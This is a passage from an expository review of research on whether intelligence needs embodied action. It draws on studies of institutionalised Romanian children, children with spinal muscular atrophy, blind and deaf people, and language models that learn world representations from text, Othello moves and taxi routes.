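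Foster care also helped some abilities much less than others. *Reduced Working Memory Mediates the Link between Early Institutional Rearing and Symptoms* reports that at 12, the two groups did not differ in symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or in scores on tests of working memory, planning and switching between rules. *Long-term effects of institutional rearing, foster care, and brain activity on memory*, by Wade, Fox and colleagues, found that some of these problems lasted into adolescence. But PsyPost's *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* reports that the fostered group coped better with everyday life at 18.

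*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combined nearly 20 years of these results. Somers, writing for Vanderbilt University, reports that the benefits remained stable into adolescence and that IQ was among the outcomes foster care affected most. A more recent follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, examined the physical health of 139 participants at an average age of 22.6. Here the fostered group did worse, with a higher body mass index and larger waists.

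### The Romanian adoptees in England

Families in England adopted many Romanian children in the two years or so after Ceaușescu's fall in December 1989. The English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed 165 of them into their twenties, along with 52 British-born adoptees who had never been in an institution. According to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, the Romanian children had spent 1 to 43 months in extreme deprivation, with an average of 12.5.

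*Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that the children entered the institutions at an average age of about ten days, which means few parents can have given them up because of a visible disability. Hardly any children could leave before the revolution, so the length of a child's stay depended largely on how old the child was when the regime fell. This was similar to random assignment, although adopters could still have chosen the healthier-looking children of a given age.

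*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* describes a step change in cognitive ability, neurological development and mental health after six months in an institution. Children who had stayed less than six months were largely unaffected, while those who had stayed longer had a much higher risk of lasting problems. The step change was visible at every age the researchers tested.

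Some of these problems are unusual. *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder* reports that 16 of 144 Romanian adoptees developed "quasi-autism", a pattern resembling autism, while none of the British adoptees did. By age 11, a quarter of the 16 had lost the autistic features. Others in the study were overfriendly with strangers or had trouble paying attention. *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* describes the attention problems as a form of ADHD that lasts into adulthood.

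Edmund Sonuga-Barke and his colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2017 on the adoptees in their early twenties. At 6 and 11, those who had spent over six months in institutions were much more likely than the British adoptees to have an IQ below 80. By their twenties this difference had disappeared, but their attention and social difficulties remained. Emotional problems such as anxiety and depression had become more common among them since childhood. About a fifth of the group had shown no significant problems at any age.

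Nuria Mackes and her colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones. The Romanian group's brains were 8.6% smaller on average, and each extra month in an institution was associated with a further reduction of about three cubic centimetres. Statistically, the difference in brain size accounted for part of the group's lower IQ and higher ADHD symptoms. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* also cites this result. The lower average IQ is consistent with the recovery that Sonuga-Barke's team found, because they counted people with an IQ below 80, and a group can have no more people below 80 than another and still have a lower average. So the adoptees recovered from serious cognitive impairment, though not necessarily to the level they would have reached without it.

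Their recovery was still much better than that of the fostered children in Bucharest, whose average IQ at 18 was below 75. Several differences could explain this. The English families had adopted their children permanently, while many of the Bucharest children changed foster homes. Humphreys and colleagues could classify the placements of 48 fostered children, and 28 of them had moved at least once by 18. Those who stayed with their first foster family scored higher, but families may also find it harder to keep children with low IQs. The Bucharest children had moved into foster care at 21 months on average, later than most of the adoptees were adopted. Adopters may also have picked healthier children, and schools and incomes differed between the two countries.

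### Sensitive periods, or a cost that grows each month

If there is a sensitive period, children who get help after a certain age should benefit much less than those who get it before. If the harm accumulates steadily instead, there should be no such age, and each extra month without help should do about as much harm as the last. The Bucharest children's scores, grouped by age at placement, fit either explanation.

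| Age on entering foster care | Score at 42 months | Score at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 94.4 | 84.8 |
| 18–24 months | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| 24–30 months | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| Over 30 months | 79.7 | 71.5 |

Scores at 42 months seem to drop for children placed after about their second birthday, who scored only about three points more than those assigned to stay in institutions. But each group contained between 8 and 22 children, and at 54 months the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Nelson and his colleagues at first considered a sensitive period covering the first two years, but then preferred the simpler conclusion that earlier is better. Scores at 42 months were about 0.85 points lower for each extra month in an institution, or roughly ten points a year. Humphreys and colleagues found a similar figure at age 18, although the evidence for it was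 borderline. According to MDedge's report on the 2023 analysis, the advantage of earlier placement had faded by adolescence for some outcomes.

Children who moved early had also spent longer in foster care by the time of any given test. To allow for this, Nelson's team compared children who moved before 18 months of age with those who moved later, after each group had spent about a year and a half with a family. The early group scored 89.6 and the late group 83.1. The difference favours early placement, but with so few children it could be due to chance.

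The evidence for a sensitive period is clearer for language. Jennifer Windsor and her colleagues (2011) tested the speech of children in the Bucharest trial at 42 months. Children who had moved to a family by about 15 months spoke as well as local children of their age, while those who had moved after 24 months were as far behind as children still in institutions. But the late movers had also had less time with their families, and a delay at 42 months need not be permanent, since Isabelle began to speak at six.

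The results from the adoptees in England fit a sensitive period better, because the risk of most problems did not keep rising after six months in an institution. A child who had left at three years old was not clearly worse off than one who had left at one. But brain volume was steadily smaller with each additional month spent in an institution. The Bucharest researchers could not have seen a threshold at six months, since the youngest children they recruited were that old. A threshold would also explain why foster care did not reduce ADHD symptoms. If the damage to attention happens in the first year, most of the fostered children moved too late to avoid it.

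Neither study can fully separate the effect of a child's age from the effect of the length of deprivation, because almost all the children entered an institution soon after birth. A child who left at 20 months had therefore been deprived for nearly 20 months. Separating the two effects would require children who lived with a family for their first year or two before entering an institution. The Czech twins, who recovered, came fairly close to this.

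The six-month threshold also leaves open which missing experience harmed the children. Babies start to prefer particular people at around that age, so the harm may have come from the lack of a constant caregiver. They also start to sit up, reach for things and crawl, so it may equally have come from having too little chance to act on objects.

### What the institutions withheld

Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and Sonuga-Barke (2011) describe a typical institution. A ward held 9 to 16 children of about the same age, and each caregiver looked after between 8 and 31. Staff moved the children to a new group two or three times in their first few years, so they lost familiar faces each time. Children ate, slept and used the toilet on a schedule, and *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* notes that they spent long periods alone. A caregiver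 with 16 children and a 12-hour day could give each child no more than 45 minutes, and feeding and washing would use up most of that, leaving little time to answer a child's babble or notice what the child was looking at.

These children could see, hear and move, and they had other children around them. They mainly lacked an adult who responded to them and talked with them. In Smith and Gasser's terms, they had few partners who adjusted to what they did.

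The Bucharest researchers tested whether caregiving explained foster care's effect on IQ. At 30 and 42 months, they filmed each child with a preferred caregiver and rated how sensitive, stimulating and affectionate the adult was. When Humphreys and colleagues adjusted for these ratings, the effect on IQ at 18 shrank by about half. When they adjusted instead for how secure the child was with the caregiver at 42 months, it shrank by about 70%. These percentages overlap, so they should not be added. Height, weight, head size and motor development did not explain the effect in the same way. This is some evidence against the idea that foster care raised IQ mainly by letting children move more, although a modest contribution from movement could easily go undetected in a study of 95 people.

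The draw determined which children went to foster care, but not how warmly each foster parent behaved. A more responsive child may bring out better care. Good foster parents may also have provided better food or schooling, and Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out either as a cause. They also can't be sure whether affection or mental stimulation mattered more, because their rating of caregiving combined the two. They suggest that affection may have mattered more, since the child's security with the caregiver also accounted for much of the effect.

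In 2008 Sonuga-Barke and his colleagues looked at adoptees in the English study who had not been underweight when they left Romania. Those who had spent more than six months in an institution still had smaller heads and more psychological problems, so hunger can't be the only cause. The same year, Russian and American researchers reported on orphanages in St Petersburg that already provided adequate food, medical care and toys. In one orphanage they trained the staff to respond warmly and reorganised the wards so that each child had a few constant caregivers. The children there improved more in their mental, social and physical development than children in an orphanage that received only the training or in one that changed nothing. The researchers did not assign children at random, but the result suggests that food and toys were not what the children needed most.

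A responsive adult talks to a child, hands over objects, carries the child to new places, and shows by reacting that the child's actions have effects. No study of institutions has separated these influences, and anyone comparing such children with a sandboxed AI would need to know which ones mattered. Deaf children whose hearing parents love them but don't sign come closer to lacking only language.

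## People born without sight, hearing or movement

Unlike children in orphanages, people born unable to see, hear or move usually lack only one kind of interaction, and most grow up in families that feed, teach and comfort them. If human intelligence depended on the kind they lack, their intelligence should be clearly impaired. The comparison is imperfect, because a disease that weakens the muscles may also affect the brain, and parents work hard to make up for what a child is missing.

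### Children who can barely move

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In type 1, muscle weakness begins in the first six months of life, and without treatment a child never sits unaided and usually dies before age two. Children with type 2 can sit but never walk. The senses work normally in every type, so these children can see and hear the world but can physically do very little in it.

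Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, reviewed a Milan hospital's records of 22 untreated children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, aged 3 to 11. All of them needed a machine to help them breathe, and some had no speech at all. In the IQ test, the children chose which of six pieces completed a pattern. An examiner pointed to each piece in turn, and the child signalled yes or no, with an eyebrow or the eyes if necessary. The median IQ was 120, no child scored below 100, and the scores had almost no correlation with how well the children could move. Thirteen children also completed a test of grammar comprehension, and their median score was average for their age.

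Since 100 is the average for healthy children, a median of 120 is suspiciously high. The clinic had seen 74 children with type 1, but the study included only those who were in stable health, could reliably signal yes and no, and had complete records. It had no control group, and an examiner who knows the answer can give it away without meaning to. In 2002, however, Alexander von Gontard and his colleagues had given a similar test to 96 children and adolescents with types 1 to 3 and found an average IQ of 109.6. Their sample was selective too. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reports that 128 of the 261 patients von Gontard's team originally identified had already died, most of them with type 1.

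Smith and Gasser linked success at finding hidden toys to crawling, so toy searches are a good test for children with type 2. In one study that Polido and colleagues review, an experimenter hid a toy in one of three cups and turned the tabletop halfway round. Twelve two-year-olds with type 2 found the toy as often as healthy children did. In another search task, 14 children with type 2 did better than healthy ones, perhaps because they reached less impulsively. These children acquired the ability without walking. Nobody tested them in their first year, though, so moving about may still help children acquire it earlier, as wheeled walkers seem to do for babies.

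Their language develops well too. *Early locomotion and the development of spatial language* studied twelve children with type 2, whose average age was 33 months. They understood words for places as well as healthy children did, and were better at producing the French for "in front of" and "behind". Woll and Sieratzki (2002), in *Toddling into language*, found that toddlers with the disease had a normal vocabulary and unusually advanced grammar. They suggest that learning to move and learning to talk compete for a young child's attention, so a child who cannot explore the room gives more attention to language.

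A study by Polido's own team had less favourable results. Twelve children with type 1 matched pairs on a screen by looking at them. They matched identical pictures as well as healthy children did, but were slower and less accurate at matching pictures to colours, capital letters to small ones, and numerals to number words. The children may have been unfamiliar with the eye-tracking equipment, and matching letters and numbers also depends on what they had been taught.

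Drugs introduced over the past decade now keep many more children with type 1 alive and let them move more. The table compares some results from treated children with the earlier ones. These results come from the review by Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, except for the figures from Zappa and colleagues and those from Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Gross Motor Function*.

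| Children | Treated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 96 with types 1 to 3 (von Gontard) | No | Average IQ 109.6 |
| 22 with type 1 (Zappa and colleagues) | No | Median IQ 120 |
| 57 with types 2 and 3 | Nearly all | 83% had a normal or higher IQ; 3% had a mild intellectual disability |
| 41 with type 1 | Yes | Median score 85, range 55 to 120 |
| 20 with type 1 | Yes | 11 scored below 85 |
| 32 with type 1, aged 18 to 30 months (Biagi and colleagues) | Yes | Median score 85 |

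The children in Biagi's study had a median score of 51.5 out of 64 on a movement scale, compared with 13 for the most severely affected children in Zappa's study and 32 for the rest. So the group that moved much better scored lower on intelligence tests, the opposite of what we would expect if movement were the main source of intelligence. But the groups took different tests at different ages, and treatment saves children whose disease might otherwise have killed them. Gnazzo and colleagues suggest three explanations for the problems of treated children: the protein these children lack also matters for brain development, many tests require movement or speech, and the children have less chance to explore and meet others. Only the third would support the embodiment hypothesis, and no study has separated the three.

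Biagi and colleagues did find that children with better hand control scored higher for thinking (a correlation of 0.65) and language (0.75), while general strength and movement showed no clear link with either. This could mean that handling objects helps children think. However, some of the thinking tasks required reaching for things, and a more severe disease could impair both the hands and the brain. Biagi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

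### Recognising actions one cannot perform

According to an influential theory, we understand other people's actions by covertly imitating them, using the motor commands we would use to act ourselves. People born without arms have never had such commands for arm movements. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2015) tested five such people. In one task, participants watched gradually revealed video of an actress miming familiar actions, such as playing the guitar. The five recognised the actions from as few frames as people with arms did.

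A harder task showed the actor only as a few moving dots at the joints. Three of the five had some trouble recognising arm actions this way, but two did well, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision alone can interpret even such poor images. They changed their minds after testing three more people. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023), the group of eight still matched 27 controls on the ordinary videos, but with the dots they were less accurate at recognising arm actions than leg actions. The researchers now think that covert imitation helps when an image is too poor for vision alone, possibly by holding the movement in memory for longer.

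Some of the eight people have some experience of using a hand, since one has working hands attached just below the shoulders and several others have a short arm or a few fingers. But research on faces supports the same conclusion as the ordinary videos. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis read expressions normally. They may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate, in which case other people could still rely on imitation.

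Judging whether a picture shows a left or a right hand seems to depend more on experience. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born with one hand made more errors on part of this task than people with two hands or people who had lost a hand later in life. The result for amputees fits the developmental claim, since having once had the hand appeared to be enough. But people born without a hand have also never seen a hand on that side from their own point of view, so the cause may be visual.

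### The reply that these people still act

Defenders of the embodiment hypothesis can reply that nobody in these studies is a passive learner. A child with spinal muscular atrophy chooses where to look and can get other people to do things by moving an eyebrow to mean "yes". Fifteen of the 22 children in Zappa's study drove powered wheelchairs with a small joystick or a sensitive switch, and all but one went to school or kindergarten. People born without arms walk and often use their feet as hands.

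The reply is correct, so these cases can't prove that watching is enough. But it also makes the hypothesis much weaker. Smith and Gasser's babies learn by turning apples over and banging toys. If raising an eyebrow can replace all that, the physical richness of the action can't be what matters most. The eyebrow, like the hand, gets a response from something in the world, usually a person, as it was for Helen Keller.

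Evidence about a person who has never been able to influence anything would be more conclusive, but it would be almost impossible to get. Researchers cannot test a child who cannot answer, so Zappa and colleagues could include only children who could communicate yes and no.

### What blind people know about how things look

In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described how a blind girl called Kelli learned words for seeing. When they asked her to look up, she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. When they told her to touch something without looking at it, she tapped it, and when they said she could now look, she felt it all over. For Kelli, "look" meant exploring with her hands. She also understood that other people saw differently and could not see an object if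 something was in the way.

Landau and Gleitman asked how Kelli could have learned this. Her mother tended to use "look" and "see" when an object was within Kelli's reach, but she did the same with words like "hold" and "give". Sentence structure distinguished the two groups better, because people say "look at this" and "see if it fits" but not "hold if it fits". Kelli's meaning for "look" therefore seems to have come from touch and from the structure of the sentences she heard.

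Marina Bedny, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues asked sighted people and adults born blind to compare animals by size, height, shape, texture and colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports, for example, that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. The two groups disagreed most about colour, although colour is easy to put into words. If blind people simply remembered what others had told them, colour should have been one of the things they knew best. Bedny's team concluded that blind people often infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, which works better for shape and texture than for colour.

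Blind people also understand much about what colours are for. In 2021 Bedny's team asked blind and sighted people about invented objects on an imaginary island. Both groups expected two examples of the same natural kind to match in colour, and expected the same of artefacts whose colour had a function, such as stop signs. Both expected this less strongly of objects like cars. But this knowledge plays a smaller part in blind people's thinking than in sighted people's. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting the same foods into groups.

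Blind and sighted people differ most on things that people mainly know by sight. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a 2025 study, compared how the two groups gestured and described different words. They were equally likely to gesture for objects that people handle, but blind people produced fewer gestures for animals and listed fewer of the animals' perceptible features. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted participants' similarity judgements differed more for birds and mammals than for places. Even so, the blind participants' brains had areas specialised for living things, as sighted people's do.

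People born blind can therefore learn through conversation and inference most of what sighted people learn by seeing, though not all the detail. Unlike a language model that learns about colour from text, the blind participants had hands, ears and people to question.

### Seeing for the first time at ten

Late surgery can show whether vision has a sensitive period. Project Prakash, which began in 2005 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds children in India who were born with treatable blindness and arranges operations for them. By 2013 it had screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400, according to *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”*.

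The project allowed researchers to test a question William Molyneux asked in 1688, which was whether a blind person who knew a cube and a sphere by touch could tell them apart by looking if they gained sight. Richard Held, who had designed the kitten carousel, and his colleagues tested five children aged 8 to 17 shortly after treatment. As *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* recounts, the children could tell objects apart by sight but could not match them to what they had felt. Those the team retested improved greatly within days. So the link between sight and touch has to be learned, but a teenager can still learn it quickly.

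Sharpness of vision recovers less. *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery* reports that children still had poor acuity after treatment, and that several could not get into ordinary schools because the schools would not make allowances for their sight or their unfamiliarity with print. A long delay in treatment therefore does lasting harm to children's vision, though they can still learn to do much of what vision is used for.

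### Deaf children who invent their own signs

More than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents (Nielson and Mayberry, 2025, *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition*). If the parents don't sign and the child cannot make out speech, the child has no language to learn from. Unlike Genie, though, the child usually has affection, toys and company.

Susan Goldin-Meadow, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, has studied homesign, the gestures that deaf children invent to communicate at home when they aren't exposed to a sign language. The children point at things and people, imitate actions with their hands, and combine these gestures in regular ways. *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* (Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow, 2025) compares the hand shapes in children's homesigns with those their hearing mothers made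 while speaking. It concludes that, without an adult model, children can begin to build a system of distinct forms, like the distinct sounds of a spoken language.

However, a community can develop a language further than a single child can. Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another until the 1970s, when a school in Managua brought deaf pupils together. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* reports that the school opened in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils and had 251 by 1983, though other accounts say it opened in 1977. The teachers concentrated on lip-reading in Spanish, but the pupils pooled their homesigns on the bus and in the playground, and a new language emerged that no adult had taught them. Younger children who joined later made it more systematic. *From Seed to System* (Kocab, Senghas and Pyers, 2022) traced part of this process by comparing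 how 34 signers from three successive age groups used their faces and heads when asking questions.

Some deaf Nicaraguans never joined the signing community and still use homesign as adults. They are sociable and deal easily with strangers, but *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that they do not show an understanding of false beliefs, even after decades of watching other people. In a typical test, someone puts an object away and leaves, and then another person moves it. Most hearing children know by about five that the first person will look where they left it.

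Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found a similar weakness in 2009 among the first generation of Nicaraguan signers, whose early version of the language had few signs for thinking and knowing. Two years later, these adults had learned more of these signs and did better on the test. This is good evidence that language helps, even in adulthood, but the groups were small and the signers had also made new friends, which may have helped too.

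### The cost of learning a first language late

Many deaf people in richer countries first encounter a sign language at school or later. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes Elissa Newport's study of 30 deaf adults who had used American Sign Language (ASL) every day for at least 30 years. All understood ASL's basic word order, but those who had started after age 12 left out required parts of signs and used others inconsistently. Even people who had started between four and six did slightly worse than those who had signed from birth.

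Three decades of practice should have made up for a slow start, so this looks like a sensitive period. Mayberry has shown that the harm extends to languages learned afterwards. She and Elizabeth Lock tested the English of people who had a different first language or had gone without one in early childhood. *The influence of language deprivation in early childhood on L2 processing* reports that deaf people who had signed from birth did as well as hearing people who had grown up speaking another language, while deaf people who had gone without an early language did much worse than both. Deafness can't explain this, because the early signers were deaf too. Like the hearing group, they had some language in early childhood.

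Nielson and Mayberry found that the age at which people began learning ASL affected how they produced real signs but not meaningless invented ones, so the difficulty isn't mainly in moving the hands either.

Many deaf people know some of the spoken language around them, so in these studies it can be hard to tell whether a sign language learned at ten is a first or second language, as *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* points out. Misclassifying people would probably make the disadvantage of learning a first language late look smaller than it is. Late learners may also have had worse schooling, which would make the disadvantage look larger.

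### Why some losses spread further than others

Blind people and people who cannot move largely compensate for what they lack, while people without early language do not. Each group has lasting trouble with the thing it missed. Children who gain sight at ten still have blurred vision, and people who learn ASL at 13 still have weak grammar. But missing early language causes wider problems, because language can supply much of what a missing sense or movement would have taught. A blind person can ask whether bears are bigger than cows, and a child who cannot lift a cup can be told what happens when somebody drops one. Homesigners, deaf people who communicate with gestures invented within their own family, have no comparable substitute, because those gestures can't convey most of what other people know.

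Homesigners have plenty of social contact, so their difficulties show that contact without a shared language is not enough. The evidence that a lack of social contact is itself harmful comes from the orphanages and Harlow's monkeys.

A few children with high IQs who have never been able to handle objects freely are enough to refute the claim that intelligence requires it, but too few to show that handling objects brings no benefit. If IQs vary as much among these children as in the general population, an average based on 22 of them is uncertain by about six points in either direction, so a real reduction in IQ could go undetected. The harm from learning a first language late is easier to detect because it is large, and it appears in both ASL and English.

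The groups have also taken different tests. Researchers gave the children with spinal muscular atrophy puzzles about patterns, asked blind adults about animals and fruit, and examined the grammar of deaf adults. The late signers might do well on the pattern puzzles, in which case the groups would differ in language and what people learn through it, rather than in intelligence as a whole.

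## AI models trained only on recorded text and video

People born without sight or movement still act in other ways, so they can't show what a learner could achieve without acting at all. A language model that has just finished pretraining is closer to such a learner, since none of its predictions changed what it read next. If the model understands the world that the text describes, then a learner can reach at least that level of understanding by reading alone.

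### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on the islands, but it notices which words tend to follow which, and eventually it predicts the replies so well that it can pose as one of the speakers. It can handle small talk, but if the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot understand them, because it has never come across a coconut or a catapult.

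The octopus lacks information more than it lacks the ability to act. A camera on each beach would let it see coconuts without touching anything. The argument therefore counts against learning from text alone, not against passive learning in general.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that a word's meaning lies mostly in how its concept relates to other concepts, rather than in the object it picks out. We understand "justice", which picks out no object, and "perpetual motion machine", though nobody will ever see one. A postage stamp could be a barcode, or too small to see, as long as someone pays for it and it gets a letter delivered, so the meaning of "stamp" depends mostly on its relations to concepts such as payment and delivery. They argue that a model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text,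 much as an astronomer can work out gravity from the movements of the moon. They accept that the octopus still lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", including what one looks like.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words may refer to things in the world even if the model has learned only from text. They imagine a man called Luke whose only information about the mathematician Peano is the false sentence that Peano, rather than Gödel, proved arithmetic to be incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so he is still referring to Peano. He can do this because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be referring to anyone. A language model also got the name from people who used it to talk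 about Peano, so its word may refer as Luke's does. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this, since it is unclear whether a model belongs to the community of speakers.

Even if they are right, being able to refer to things through a word's history is not much use to the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, but may mistake a beech for one. Bender and Koller asked what a model could learn, and the history of the word "coconut" doesn't teach its user to recognise coconuts.

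*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) questions the thought experiment. Suppose the octopus had also tapped the transatlantic internet cable and spent twenty years reading everything that passed through it. It would know a great deal about coconuts and might need little more to recognise one. Piantadosi and Hill cite a finding by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that language models can match their internal structure to that of the real world after only a few examples. If that holds widely, a system that learned from text in isolation could make up much of what it had missed soon after its release.

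According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that the way to make progress is to examine what models represent internally. The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), suggests looking for structure that a model shares with the world, as a street map represents a city by sharing its layout. A model might be able to reconstruct such a layout from records, so Williams notes that the octopus argument is most forceful if only causal contact can connect a symbol with a thing.

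### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for an internal layout of this kind in a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves records only where each disc was placed, for example "C5", so working out the current colour of a square requires following the game from the start.

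The model received only these lists, with no information about the rules or about which squares were neighbours. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that open at C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

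Li and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the numbers inside the model. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, while probes of an untrained model were wrong about 26%. A successful probe shows that the model contains this information, but not that the model uses it. So the researchers changed the model's internal numbers until the probe reported a different colour for one square, without changing the list of moves. The model then predicted the legal moves on the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the change. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

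Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe to read the board reliably. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white, so a much simpler probe is enough when researchers look for "mine" and "yours". In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board from them with up to 99% accuracy.

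So a learner can work out the hidden state of a world in which it has never acted. But Othello is a favourable case, because the list of moves determines the board completely and the moves were random, so no hidden factor influenced both what the players did and what followed. Ordinary text is less favourable, because most writers leave out a great deal and have unstated reasons for what they do.

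### Good predictions from poor maps

A model can also predict well without having learned much. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

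Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same street corner, the same onward journeys are possible after both, so a model with a correct map should treat them alike. They applied the test to models trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they treated as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each set of directions consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and a third on random routes.

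The next turn the models predicted was nearly always legal, and the shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But the models differed greatly on harder tests. The table shows their scores on the equivalent-routes test, where 1 is perfect, and the share of routes that stayed valid when the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with the legal turn that the model rated least likely. The last column gives results from *World Modeling in Transformers*, in which Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later tried to read the taxi's position from inside each model.

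| Training routes | Number of routes | Equivalent-routes score | Valid routes with detours | Intersections identifiable with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 91 million | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

Even the wandering model scored only 50% on the equivalent-routes test. When Vafa and colleagues drew a map from its routes, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that none of the models had come close to recovering the street map.

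Beckmann and colleagues disagree, arguing that the wandering model has an accurate map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position on it. They changed the model's internal numbers to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to the destination, and in 93% of 200 test cases the model then chose the correct turn from the new position. Inserting random intersections worked only 8% of the time. They also found that the model records the direction of the destination. They attribute the errors to thousands of intersections sharing a small internal space, so that their representations overlap and the model confuses one with another on long, unusual journeys. Training journeys typically began 9 moves from the destination, while the journeys used to produce the strange map began a median of 32 moves away. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share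 of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Even under their analysis, the two models trained on efficient routes had poor internal maps. None of the models had driven anywhere, so the difference between these two and the model trained on wandering routes came from the behaviour in the recordings. An efficient driver hardly ever turns away from the destination, so the recordings rarely show where a wrong turn leads. The wandering model also had more data, but of the other two, the one trained on ten times as many journeys was not clearly better.

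Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The model trained on random games handled forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. A learner seems to need records of exploration, but it doesn't have to do the exploring itself.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that making the network deeper substantially improved its performance on the Manhattan task, so some of the weakness that Vafa and colleagues found may also have come from the particular networks they used.

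Knowledge that is good enough for one task may not carry over to another. In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths well but failed to apply Newton's laws when the researchers adapted it to related physics problems. Language models of the time had similar weaknesses. In the 2024 study, GPT-4, which is now several generations old, solved a full set of simple seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike.

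### Words for things people do with their bodies

Board positions and street maps are much simpler than most of what people write about. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how models and people rated about 4,442 ordinary words. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500, which covered qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning was, how easily people could picture it, and how much they experienced it through touch or by moving their legs. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities that involve neither the senses nor movement, less close on the senses, and least close on movement.

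An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives detailed figures for two OpenAI models. In the table, 1 means a model ranked the words exactly as people did, and 0 means its ranking had no relationship to theirs.

| Quality rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
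| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
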